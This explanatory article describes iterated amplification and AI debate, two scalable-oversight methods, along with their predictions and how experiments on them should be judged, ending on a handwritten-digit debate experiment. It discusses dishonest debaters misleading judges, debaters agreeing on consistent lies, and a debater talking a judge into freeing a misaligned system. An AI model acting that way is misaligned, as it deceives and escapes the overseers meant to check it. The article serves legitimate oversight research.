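# Testing iterated amplification and AI debate: what was predicted and what the experiments found

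## How iterated amplification and debate are meant to work

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposed methods for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018, debate in May and amplification in October, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers. The methods belong to a field now called scalable oversight, which looks for ways a weaker supervisor can correctly judge the work of a more capable AI system. In both methods, the supervisor gets help from the same kind of system they are supervising. Researchers have since tested parts of both proposals with human judges and with language models.

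### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning system improves by adjusting itself to a training signal, a measure of how well it did on each attempt. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a summary for general readers, Christiano and Amodei sorted tasks by the source of that signal. A program can count the score in a game of Go, and a person can supply the right labels for photographs. Some tasks are too hard for a person to perform but easy enough to judge; *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gave the example of a robot doing a backflip. Other tasks, such as designing a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, are too hard for a person to do, and a person can't tell whether the work is good by looking at it.

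Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, estimated that waiting to see how the transit system performs would take ten years for each new data point. The usual alternative is to reward something easier to measure, which creates a safety problem. A system rewarded for the satisfaction that users report may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and write up the most surprising one. The paper could look excellent, and even an expert would find it hard to judge all of it directly.

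### Amplification: training on a person with helpers

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a human uses a model while supervising it. The human answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, the model is trained to imitate the assisted human, and the process repeats. They wrote *H* for the human, *X* for the model, and Amplify^H(*X*) for the two working together.

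Suppose the question is which of two transit designs is better. The person breaks it into subquestions, such as which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what risks each one carries. A copy of *X* answers each subquestion, and the person weighs the answers and gives a verdict. The original question and the verdict form one training example. *X* learns from many such examples to produce the verdict without the subquestions. In the next round, the person works with copies of this improved *X*.

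At the start *X* answers at random, so the person ignores it and answers only questions that are easy enough to do alone. Once *X* has learned to answer those, the person can rely on it for the easy pieces of slightly harder questions, which *X* then learns to answer too. In the transit case, *X* might first learn to estimate what a comparable project cost, later to forecast construction costs from several such estimates, and later still to compare total costs, including maintenance and years of disruption. If every question splits into three, ten levels of splitting produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 small questions, although the person never handles more than three answers at a time. The finished model answers directly, without going through this tree, and it may have found shortcuts that look nothing like the way the person divided the work.

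Even so, a person would have to work through a great many questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a second model, *H*′, which learns to predict which subquestions the person asks and how he or she combines the answers. *H*′ and *X* together then generate most of the training examples. The person still has to keep supplying new demonstrations, because *X* keeps changing and produces kinds of answers that *H*′ has not been trained on.

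The subquestions about transit are partly factual, but combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how much disruption today is worth a cheaper system in thirty years. Nobody has a formula for these judgements, so a person makes them. Christiano and colleagues hoped that *X* would learn them from how the person weighs the answers, while also becoming more competent.

The scheme depends on the claim that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy (the decomposition claim). Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the team is still worth imitating, and once *X* has caught up, the team moves ahead again. The copies can work one after another, so a task need not be suitable for parallel work, and they don't compete with each other for personal advantage. Christiano and colleagues conceded that solving the pieces of an interesting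 problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, but they relied on the trained model to recover that efficiency.

### Debate: training on an argument before a judge

Debate is a game in which two AI systems argue before a judge and each is rewarded for winning. The judge is the person or weaker model that decides a debate or, in other set-ups, rates an answer. Irving and colleagues laid out the game in five steps:

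1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge is told to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The designers train the debaters by self-play, in which a model competes against itself, as DeepMind's Go programs did. They can also save the judge's time by training another model to predict the verdicts. After training, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer, on the theory that a model trained this way gives answers it could defend.

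The paper uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge may well think the question is settled. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns because they do not believe another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of certainty does not end the debate, because the judge had forgotten about passports when Bob suggested Bali and did not know about expedited service when Alice objected. A debater also may not switch answers. If Alice had replied to Bali with "no, Hawaii", Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

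This exchange leaves out a great deal, including the beaches, the weather in February and everything about Hawaii. All the possible statements and replies form a branching tree. With ten possible statements at each turn and six turns, the tree has a million branches, and the judge hears one of them. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving explained that one branch may be enough because the debaters choose their statements to win. If Alice's answer rests on several supporting claims and one of them is false, Bob, if he is a strong debater, will attack that one. If Bob attacks the claim he thinks is weakest and it holds up, this is evidence that the others would have held up too. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play a single game of Go learns something about which of them is better, without being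 able to evaluate the moves.

By the same reasoning, a judge can deal with answers that are too long to read. Irving imagined two debaters who each write a 300-page book, and one of them hides a malicious argument in the middle. The other debater only has to point to that passage.

But the reliability of the inference depends on the opponent's ability. Irving's own counterexample was a debate about whether black swans exist, in a world that contains exactly one. A debater who denies their existence can challenge the opponent to produce a black swan, and if the opponent is too weak to find it, the false claim stands. To measure how much the opponent contributes, experimenters therefore need a comparison without one. They usually use consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong. Consultancy also differs from the 2018 game in that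 debaters in that game choose what to defend, so neither has to lie.

### What a debate could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues backed the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*². For *n* = 50, *n*² is 2,500, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about a quadrillion. The polynomial-time program represents a careful person with limited time.

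Which questions such a judge can answer depends on the help available. Working alone, the judge can answer questions in the class P, those that a program can solve in polynomial time. If a single adviser proposes an answer with some evidence, and the judge only has to check it, the range widens to the class NP. A very large sudoku is an example, since it is hard to fill in but quick to check. In symbols, the judge's program *H* takes the question *q* and the evidence *x* as input, and the answer is yes if ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1, meaning that there is some *x* the judge would accept.

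Many claims have no such short piece of evidence behind them. Showing that a move in Go wins, for example, requires dealing with every possible reply. Debate brings in Bob to look for a reply that defeats Alice's statement, and the formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, which means that Alice has a statement *x* that convinces the judge whatever *y* Bob comes up with. Every further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating formula of this type. The debaters play the formula out, with Alice choosing the *x*'s and Bob the *y*'s. Computer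 scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, although no one has proved it.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must then split her count between the two halves of the range. Bob picks the half he disputes, and she has to split that count again.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
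|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

The judge now has to check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could not have avoided this, because when a total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. If she had said six and split it honestly, Bob would have found nothing to attack. The judge did four additions and looked at one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers takes a hundred rounds. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that any problem such debates can decide can also be decided by a debate in which the number of bits the judge inspects grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

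Irving and colleagues called all this an analogy. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example of counting primes, Bob must be able to count them himself to know which half is wrong, and the best method that the 2018 paper cites takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers of *n* bits, or about a quadrillion steps for *n* = 100. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, identified this demand on the honest debater as the limitation of the original framework, and later protocols relax it for narrower classes of problems. The theorem also assumes optimal play, but OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that self-play is not guaranteed to reach it. The judge in the theorem has little time but, unlike a human judge, never makes a mistake. The halving trick,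 which also works for checking a long simulation, fails when the simulation involves chance, because Alice could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable.

Complexity theorists have known since 1992 that a single untrusted adviser can also convince a polynomial-time judge of anything in PSPACE, provided that the judge can question the adviser. This raises the question of whether a second debater is necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that the older result depends on a mathematically exact statement of the problem. It fails when some steps depend on a black box, which one can consult but not look inside, and human judgement is a black box in this sense. Competing debaters can still make efficient checking possible in that case.

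### How the two methods are related

Debate grew out of amplification. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he had been trying to make amplification work with modules that explain answers, modules that explain those explanations, and so on indefinitely. DeepMind's AlphaGo gave him an idea for a simpler design. If one module looks for flaws in an answer and the next looks for flaws in that criticism, the result is a two-player game, and machine learning had become very good at those. In complexity theory, PSPACE is the class of problems that can be decided by adversarial games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or equivalently by recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. Irving and colleagues therefore expected the two methods to have similar capabilities, at least in theory. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI,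 also introduced it as a close relative of amplification.

The main practical difference is who divides up the question. In amplification a person does it and may overlook something. Irving's example was a group of people assessing a job applicant. None of them wants to be racist, but bias affects their answers at every step, and nobody thinks to ask whether the applicant's name has influenced them. In a debate, a debater can raise that question. Irving doubted that people could learn to split questions completely enough to be reliable, and he thought debate would be easier for them.

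Debate also considers more possibilities in fewer steps than amplification. In amplification, a person splits a question into perhaps two to ten parts, whereas a debater can choose any statement. To find the best of 1,000 vacation spots by comparing them in pairs, amplification needs a tree ten levels deep, while a debate needs only two statements, one proposing a spot and one naming a better spot. This makes debate depend on strong debaters, as the black swan example illustrates.

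The two methods also differ in their incentives. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate the answer comes from a debater with a stake in the overall outcome. Christiano and colleagues considered this the largest conceptual difference between the methods. The easiest versions of amplification train by imitation and give feedback at every step, whereas debate uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and gives the reward only after the judge has decided the whole game.

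None of these differences is fixed. Designers could train the part of an amplification system that asks subquestions to look for inconsistencies, which would make it behave much like an opposing debater, or they could train debaters partly on statements written by people. The two methods also rely on similar assumptions about people. Debate depends on the refutation claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Amplification in its basic form needs lying to be harder than questioning a lie when a human asks the questions, which demands more of the human.

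## What the 2018 papers predicted

The refutation claim is about how judges and debaters behave, so a proof cannot settle it, and experiments could show it to be false. Irving and colleagues made it the central claim of the debate paper and wrote that its truth in any particular setting is an empirical matter. The two 2018 papers also contain a theorem and several hopes. The theorem, which concerns PSPACE, has been proved, so an experiment can at most show that human judges are too unlike the program that stands in for them in the theorem. If the refutation claim is true, Irving and colleagues wrote, "we can hope for" three further things, but those hopes could fail even if the claim holds. For instance, an honest debater might beat every liar, while no known training method produces an honest debater.

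### Eight predictions and what would count against them

The first six predictions come from the debate paper of May 2018.

1. The refutation claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This is an empirical claim. Irving and colleagues proposed testing it by making one debater honest and the other a liar. A liar who regularly beats a capable honest opponent would count against it.

2. Honesty at every equilibrium: "both agents try to tell the truth in the most convincing manner possible." This is a hope. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. Two debaters who mislead the judge, and who could not win more often by being honest, would count against it.

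3. Stable self-play: "It is possible to find approximate Nash equilibria with some version of gradient descent." This is a hope about the usual way of training neural networks, by many small corrections. Irving and colleagues described how it might fail. Both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Honesty that comes and goes during training would count against the prediction.

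4. Little loss of capability: at equilibrium, "debate agents are approximately as strong as unrestricted AI." This is also a hope. It would fail if models trained by debate gave clearly worse answers than similar models trained without safety measures.

5. Opinions that settle: "by the final statement future argument should be unconvincing." Irving and colleagues presented this as a requirement for debate to work, and they suggested asking judges for their opinion at several points. If the last statement still swings judges to the other side, debate is failing.

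6. Less bias: "debate may be applicable to fairness and bias questions." This is a tentative hope. The proposed test takes a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and compares one-step debates with debates of two or three steps. Bias that stays the same or grows would count against it.

The amplification paper, which Christiano and colleagues published in October 2018, adds two more.

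7. The decomposition claim: "a human can coordinate multiple copies of *X* to perform better" than one copy. This is an empirical claim, and the paper calls it the key assumption. The collaboration may be inefficient, since "it just needs to help *at all*." A person whose answers with several copies are no better than the answers of a single copy would count against it.

8. Cheap splitting: "learning decompositions can be much cheaper than learning complex behaviors directly." Christiano and colleagues expected this to hold for realistic tasks, because splitting a question with *X*'s help is easier than answering it without *X*. It would fail if a model needed about as many human demonstrations of splitting as it would need correct answers to learn the task directly.

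Predictions 2 and 4 are hard to test because they describe debaters at equilibrium, and no practical system plays optimally. The practical question is how debaters behave near equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that such debaters, though they would sometimes miss an argument, would not deliberately mislead the judge. They called this hope "far from a solid argument" and expected the outcome to depend on the judge's instructions, especially on how much credit a debater gets for a better argument compared with exposing a flaw. If trained debaters do mislead judges, a defender of prediction 2 can always reply that the debaters were not close enough to equilibrium.

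Christiano and colleagues supported the decomposition claim by pointing to human organizations, which often do much better than individuals. But amplification needs an improvement in every round. If at some level of ability the assisted person is no better than a single copy, the model has nothing more to learn from that person and progress stops. A good result at one level is therefore weak evidence about the next. Errors also accumulate. If an answer depends on three subanswers, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 86%.

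As for prediction 8, the 2018 experiments used a program in place of the person, and 6,000 to 24,000 calls to it took the place of tens of millions of labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to require many more demonstrations. The comparison is also possible only on tasks for which somebody can supply correct answers, and amplification is meant for tasks where nobody can. In OpenAI's announcement, Irving and colleagues similarly hoped that debate might reduce the number of examples needed to teach human goals, even for systems that people can already supervise.

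### The authors' own reasons to worry

Irving and colleagues gave ten reasons why debate might fail, several of which concern the judge. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by what they already believe instead of by its logic. Possible remedies include taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training judges. Of the psychological studies the paper cites, two found that time pressure makes the bias worse and another did not. In a 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving called human flaws the most important reason for concern.

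Judges may also fail to understand the debate. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single step, where one of them, Alice, accepts three statements about objects called functors but rejects a fourth that follows from them. In principle, the judge can rule against her without knowing what a functor is. But people may not be able to do this reliably, and a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw. A debate could also run to a hundred statements while the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. The theorem still holds for such a judge, but a human might make more mistakes. When a question was too hard for debate, Irving and colleagues thought an honest admission of ignorance would be acceptable but successful lies could be disastrous.

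A debate follows one line of argument, but some answers depend on many pieces of evidence taken together. A doctor, for example, may base a diagnosis on six weak signs, none of which would be convincing alone. A debater can summarize all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works if the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether it would work in general. More sophisticated reasoning might require methods that people do not yet understand, and a debater would first have to convince the judge that those methods are sound.

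Even simple statistics are hard to defend in a debate. To defend a figure for the average height of everyone in the world, a debater would need the same repeated halving as in the prime-counting example, which takes about 33 rounds for eight billion people. In the interview, Irving suggested a shortcut in which the judge picks one person at random and penalizes the debater by the square of the difference between that person's height and the claimed average. The true mean gets the smallest penalty on average, so the debater does best to state it at once. Irving had no comparable solution for intuitive forecasts, such as sensing that it will rain tomorrow after having looked at a lot of past weather. Machine learning is good at this kind of pattern recognition, and prediction 4 may fail if debate cannot use it.

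Debate might reduce a model's capability in other ways. A model may need extra capacity to argue for an answer as well as find it, and people give judgements more slowly than a simulated environment gives rewards. But Irving and colleagues suggested that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and that a strong model might do it even without training for debate.

The game's incentives may also be unsafe. A losing debater might gamble on a misleading statement, much as a losing Go player may start a large fight, because a narrow loss is no better than a heavy one. Judges could discourage this by awarding a score between −1 and 1 instead of a win or loss, but that is harder for them. The paper also addresses the objection that training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would not help, since nobody has a definition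 of honesty to apply in advance, and the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. A strong enough debater might also talk the judge into doing something dangerous. Short statements make this harder and the opponent can warn the judge, but one success could be enough to free a misaligned system from control.

In the interview, Irving raised another concern about the model that predicts the judge's verdicts. If that model has to reason as well as a person before the debaters can learn anything useful, the designers must first align a human-level judge, which is the kind of problem debate was supposed to solve. He hoped that checking whether one statement is consistent with the next would be easier than producing a long chain of reasoning, but he said the question was unresolved.

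Christiano and colleagues did not make a similar list for amplification, but they conceded that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks." They also noted that the training questions must cover every kind of subquestion that arises, and they left the system's designer to choose them. A model trained only on whole transit plans, for example, would have no practice estimating the cost of a tunnel.

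### The 2019 call for experiments with people

Researchers could study many of these worries without waiting for better AI. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed replacing both AI debaters with people, since language models could not yet hold a real debate. They restated the aim as the hypothesis that optimal play "results in true, useful answers to questions", and proposed that each experiment address the question "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" They also announced that OpenAI was hiring social scientists for this work.

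The prediction is about winning debaters. If experimenters choose debaters at random, the honest ones may win because the liars are inexperienced, and people who practised might learn to lie successfully. Experimenters should therefore train their debaters, let them compete and keep the ones who win most. Even then, there may be a better way of lying that nobody has found.

Irving and Askell listed nine criteria for choosing a task. Experimenters must know the right answer, the judge must not know it beforehand, and the wrong answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge. The full argument should be too long for one debater to write out, or the experiment will not test the exchange between them. The judge also needs some way to check what the debaters say. For example, two people who have seen a coin land cannot usefully debate the result before a judge who cannot look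 at the coin.

Human liars may also give themselves away in ways that an AI would not. OpenAI staff had informally played a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. But a judge can expose the liar by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because the liar has to invent details that the honest player can simply describe. An AI may have no such difficulty, so the honest player's success might not carry over to AI debaters.

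Irving and Askell also described informal debates on theoretical computer science before people who did not know the subject. In one, the judge misunderstood the question from the start, the honest debater did not notice, and the judge sided with the liar. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. The liar claimed to have a fast algorithm. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest debater used theirs to show that the algorithm broke the basic rule of quantum mechanics that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. Everyone who judged the debate identified the liar. Irving and Askell presented the transcript as an illustration, not as data.

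Irving and Askell suspected that debate's effect would depend on whether the judge's ability was above a threshold. Debate improves a good judge, who can follow an argument that he or she could not have thought of. A judge who welcomes arguments that support a prejudice may become more prejudiced. Debate could therefore help one group of judges and harm another, which makes a result from a single group hard to generalize. They called the threshold model an intuition. The threshold might differ from question to question, or there might be a wide middle range in which debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails.

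Irving and Askell modelled their proposed research programme on Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, which identified amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and found that brief training improved people's forecasts. They wanted to know whether some people are similarly good at judging debates, whether others can learn to be, and whether the skill carries over from one subject to another. This carry-over is essential because debate is meant for questions on which nobody can check the judge's record.

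The main worry in the 2018 papers was that experiments would make a method look sound when it was not. The papers also predicted that alignment would become harder as systems became more capable, so a negative result might be easier to trust. If debate fails when ordinary people argue, there is little reason to expect it to succeed when a debater is far more capable than the judge.

### Predictions that came later

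Irving and colleagues did not say what debate in natural language should outperform, or by how much. Their numerical results come from a program that recognizes handwritten digits. The only comparison they proposed for debates in words was between one-step and longer debates, in prediction 6. So if judges were right 70% of the time alone and 74% after a debate, the 2018 paper would give no basis for calling this a success or a disappointment. Irving and Askell discussed direct questioning as an alternative to debate. They also thought a finding that one format is better than another would be more likely to hold for future systems than any absolute level of accuracy.

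Two further predictions, which researchers have tested from 2023 on, make the comparison explicit.

9. Judges become more accurate as debaters become more skilled. The 2018 argument depends on strong debaters but does not state this relationship. Irving and Askell came close to it in February 2019, when they wrote that "answer quality will degrade" if debaters cannot tell which lines of argument would win. Their worry about practised liars points the other way. Accuracy that stays flat or falls as both debaters improve would count against the prediction.

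10. Judges are more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. Neither 2018 paper mentions consultancy, and the theorem does not imply this result. A single adviser cannot fool the error-free judge in the theorem. A human judge can be fooled, and the prediction concerns whether an opponent prevents that. It is closer to the refutation claim, because if lies are easier to refute than to tell, removing the person who refutes them should make the judge less accurate. Consultancy that leaves judges as accurate as debate does would count against it.

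## When an experiment tests a proposal, shown on the two experiments of 2018

Both 2018 papers report an experiment in which the method did what its designers hoped. How much each result supports its method depends on what the experimenters would have seen if the method did not work. Philosophers of science have argued over this kind of question for more than a century, and their standards apply to the 2018 experiments and to later ones.

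### Predictions that take a risk

Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, traced his answer to Vienna in 1919, where admirers of the psychologist Alfred Adler saw his theory confirmed everywhere. Popper once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory, and Adler, who had never seen the child, immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority. Popper came to regard this ease as a weakness. He gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both actions by feelings of inferiority, which made the first man need to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Since no behaviour could have counted against the theory, behaviour that fitted it was poor evidence for it.

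Einstein's theory of gravitation made the risky prediction that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and again at night. If Arthur Eddington's expedition had found no shift in 1919, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from "a serious but unsuccessful attempt to falsify the theory", and he called such evidence corroborating. He proposed to judge a theory by asking "what tests, what trials, it has withstood". He thought it a mistake to ask how probable a theory is, so corroboration is not a probability.

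A believer in debate could reason as Adler did, explaining an honest debater's win by saying that lies are hard to defend, and a liar's win by saying that the honest debater was not strong enough yet. Someone ready to give either explanation cannot learn from the result whether debate works.

### Deciding what to blame

Sometimes, though, the honest debater really was too weak. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that a physicist never tests one hypothesis alone. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Newton's system also included assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles, so according to Duhem, the result showed that something in the system was wrong but not which part. He thought physicists could have built a projectile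 theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to try. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out from a patient's symptoms which organ is ill, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

Experimenters also need auxiliary assumptions to get a prediction from the refutation claim. They assume that the debaters are skilled, that the judge understands the rules and pays attention, that the debate is long enough, and that their own answer key is correct. If judges side with liars, the reason may be that one of these assumptions is false. But experimenters can check some of them separately by asking specialists to review the answer key, quizzing the judges on the rules, and matching the debaters against opponents of known strength. The more of these checks the experiment passes, the harder it is to blame the result on anything but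 the refutation claim.

Defenders of a theory can always blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption, and Popper warned that doing so just to save the theory lowers its scientific standing. Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good changes to a theory from bad ones. A change is progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them turn out to be right. It is degenerating if it only explains away the failure. Suppose judges do badly in long debates and a supporter of debate blames fatigue. That explanation predicts that the same judges will do better if they take a break halfway through. If they do, the supporter has learned something about judges. If they don't, and the supporter then blames the lighting, the changes are degenerating.

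Lakatos's rule depends on what counts as new. In 1973 Elie Zahar argued that a fact already known can still count as a novel prediction if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. On Zahar's view this supports Einstein's theory, because the theory gives the right figure and Einstein did not use that figure to build it. John Worrall, who developed the same idea, argued that a theory gains no further support from matching a measurement that the theorist used to set one of its adjustable parts. Similarly, if designers adjust the rules of debate until honest debaters win on a hundred questions, those wins don't test the rules, and the designers need to try the rules on new questions.

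Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, puts less weight on when someone thought of a hypothesis than on whether the test could have exposed an error. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two requirements. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the test must be severe, meaning that it would very probably have produced worse agreement if the hypothesis were false.

Mayo (2018) illustrates how this requirement can fail with clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, which more than a hundred patients signed up for. The trials relied on a model meant to predict which chemotherapy would work for each patient. Its developers had checked the model against held-back data, but they had removed over half of the original samples and kept the ones that fitted best. When researchers at another centre kept the held-back data properly separate, the predictions were no better than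 chance. The model would have passed the developers' check whether or not it worked, which Mayo calls "bad evidence, no test". She adds that announcing a hypothesis beforehand does not prevent bias, because people still select and interpret the data. The same data can also sometimes both suggest a claim and test it stringently. An advance prediction is therefore useful because it shows that nobody fitted the claim to the result, but it does not make a weak test stronger.

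### When "some version of this will work"

Einstein's theory predicted a single figure for the shift of the stars, whereas debate is a family of designs. Irving and colleagues suggested letting both debaters speak at the same time, using a different pair of debaters at each step, and giving each debater access to the other's internal computations. If one version fails, a supporter can try another. Ten yes-or-no design choices give 1,024 versions, and nobody will test them all. The claim that some version will work is false only if every version fails, so one failure is weak evidence against that claim. A failure is more serious when it is caused by something all the versions share, such as a judge who hears only a small part of the argument.

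An engineer might reply that refutation is the wrong goal, because some experiments are meant to produce data for design. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who turned to the history of his field, described such a case in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). From 1916 to 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model aircraft propellers at Stanford. No theory of the time predicted propeller performance well enough for designers, so Durand and Lesley varied the shape systematically and measured the results in a wind tunnel, producing data that a designer could use to choose a propeller. Duhem also recognized this kind of work. He separated experiments of testing from experiments of application, which use accepted theories without putting them in doubt, such as measuring a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb.

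Many experiments on debate resemble Durand and Lesley's propeller tests. They give designers engineering feedback by showing which of two formats does better. But an aircraft builder can measure the thrust of the propeller that will go on the aircraft, whereas debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Its designers can measure it only on questions they already have the answers to. To trust it on the questions that matter, they need a reason to think its success will carry over. The refutation claim is supposed to provide that reason, so it needs to be tested as well as improved on.

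### Three questions and a worked example

These standards lead to three questions about any experiment on debate or amplification:

1. Did anyone predict the result beforehand, or at least build the proposal without using it?
2. Could the result have gone the other way?
3. Would a rival explanation have predicted it too?

The question about rivals goes back to Popper. According to Mayo's reconstruction of his view in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (2006), a theory passes a severe test if it fits the data and its existing rivals either fail to predict the data or predict the opposite. She objects that this is too lenient. A rival that nobody has thought of may fit just as well, and the first theory proposed could count as the best tested because it has no rivals yet.

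A likelihood ratio makes the comparison with a rival precise. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true. Suppose judges hear 20 debates and the honest debater wins 15. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If debate works, let the honest debater's chance of winning each debate be 75%. If the judges are only guessing, it is 50%. The ratio is

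(0.75¹⁵ × 0.25⁵) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 14,

so the result is about 14 times as probable if debate works as it is if the judges are guessing. That looks like good evidence. But perhaps the right answers simply sounded more plausible, and the judges would have picked them 70% of the time without hearing any debate. Against this rival the ratio is

(0.75¹⁵ × 0.25⁵) / (0.70¹⁵ × 0.30⁵) ≈ 1.1,

and the same 15 wins are almost worthless. The experimenters could run hundreds more debates to separate 75% from 70%. It would be simpler to have other judges answer the same questions without a debate. If those judges are right only half the time, plausibility does not explain the wins.

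Mayo gives two reasons not to rely on likelihood ratios alone. One is that they compare only the hypotheses chosen for the comparison. She discusses an example from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whose Bayesian account of severe testing she criticizes. Seeing a single white swan supports "90% of swans are white" infinitely better than "all swans are black", because the sighting would be impossible if all swans were black. But it hardly rules out that 30% of swans are white.

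Her other reason is that the ratio does not depend on how many attempts the researchers made. Suppose they try twelve debate formats, none of which has any effect, with 20 debates each. Each format has about a 2% chance of giving the honest debater 15 or more wins, but the chance that at least one of the twelve does so is about 22%. If the researchers publish only a format in which the honest debater won 15 times, its likelihood ratio against guessing is still 14. Mayo notes that many Bayesian statisticians accept this consequence, because they hold that the evidence depends only on how probable the hypotheses make the observed data. Readers can allow for the other eleven formats only if they know about them, and the danger of being misled is greater for a proposal with a thousand possible versions than for a theory with one.

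### Debate over handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They wanted debaters who were more capable than the judge, which was hard to arrange with the systems of 2018. So they gave the debaters an advantage in knowledge rather than reasoning, by letting them see an image that the judge could not. Many later experiments do the same, with a text in place of the image.

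In each game, one player is honest and the other has to lie. Each names a digit, and then they take turns revealing one pixel of the image until the judge has seen four or six. They may reveal only pixels that are part of the pen strokes. A player cannot fake a pixel, but the liar can pick pixels that mislead the judge. The judge is a neural network that Irving and colleagues trained in advance to recognize digits from a few random pixels. It scores each digit, and the player whose digit scores higher wins. The players are search programs that try 10,000 continuations before each move and can query the judge as they search, which brings them close to the best possible play.

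Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar does not have to name a digit in advance and wins whenever the judge's top choice among all ten digits is wrong.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins, liar not committed | Honest player's wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

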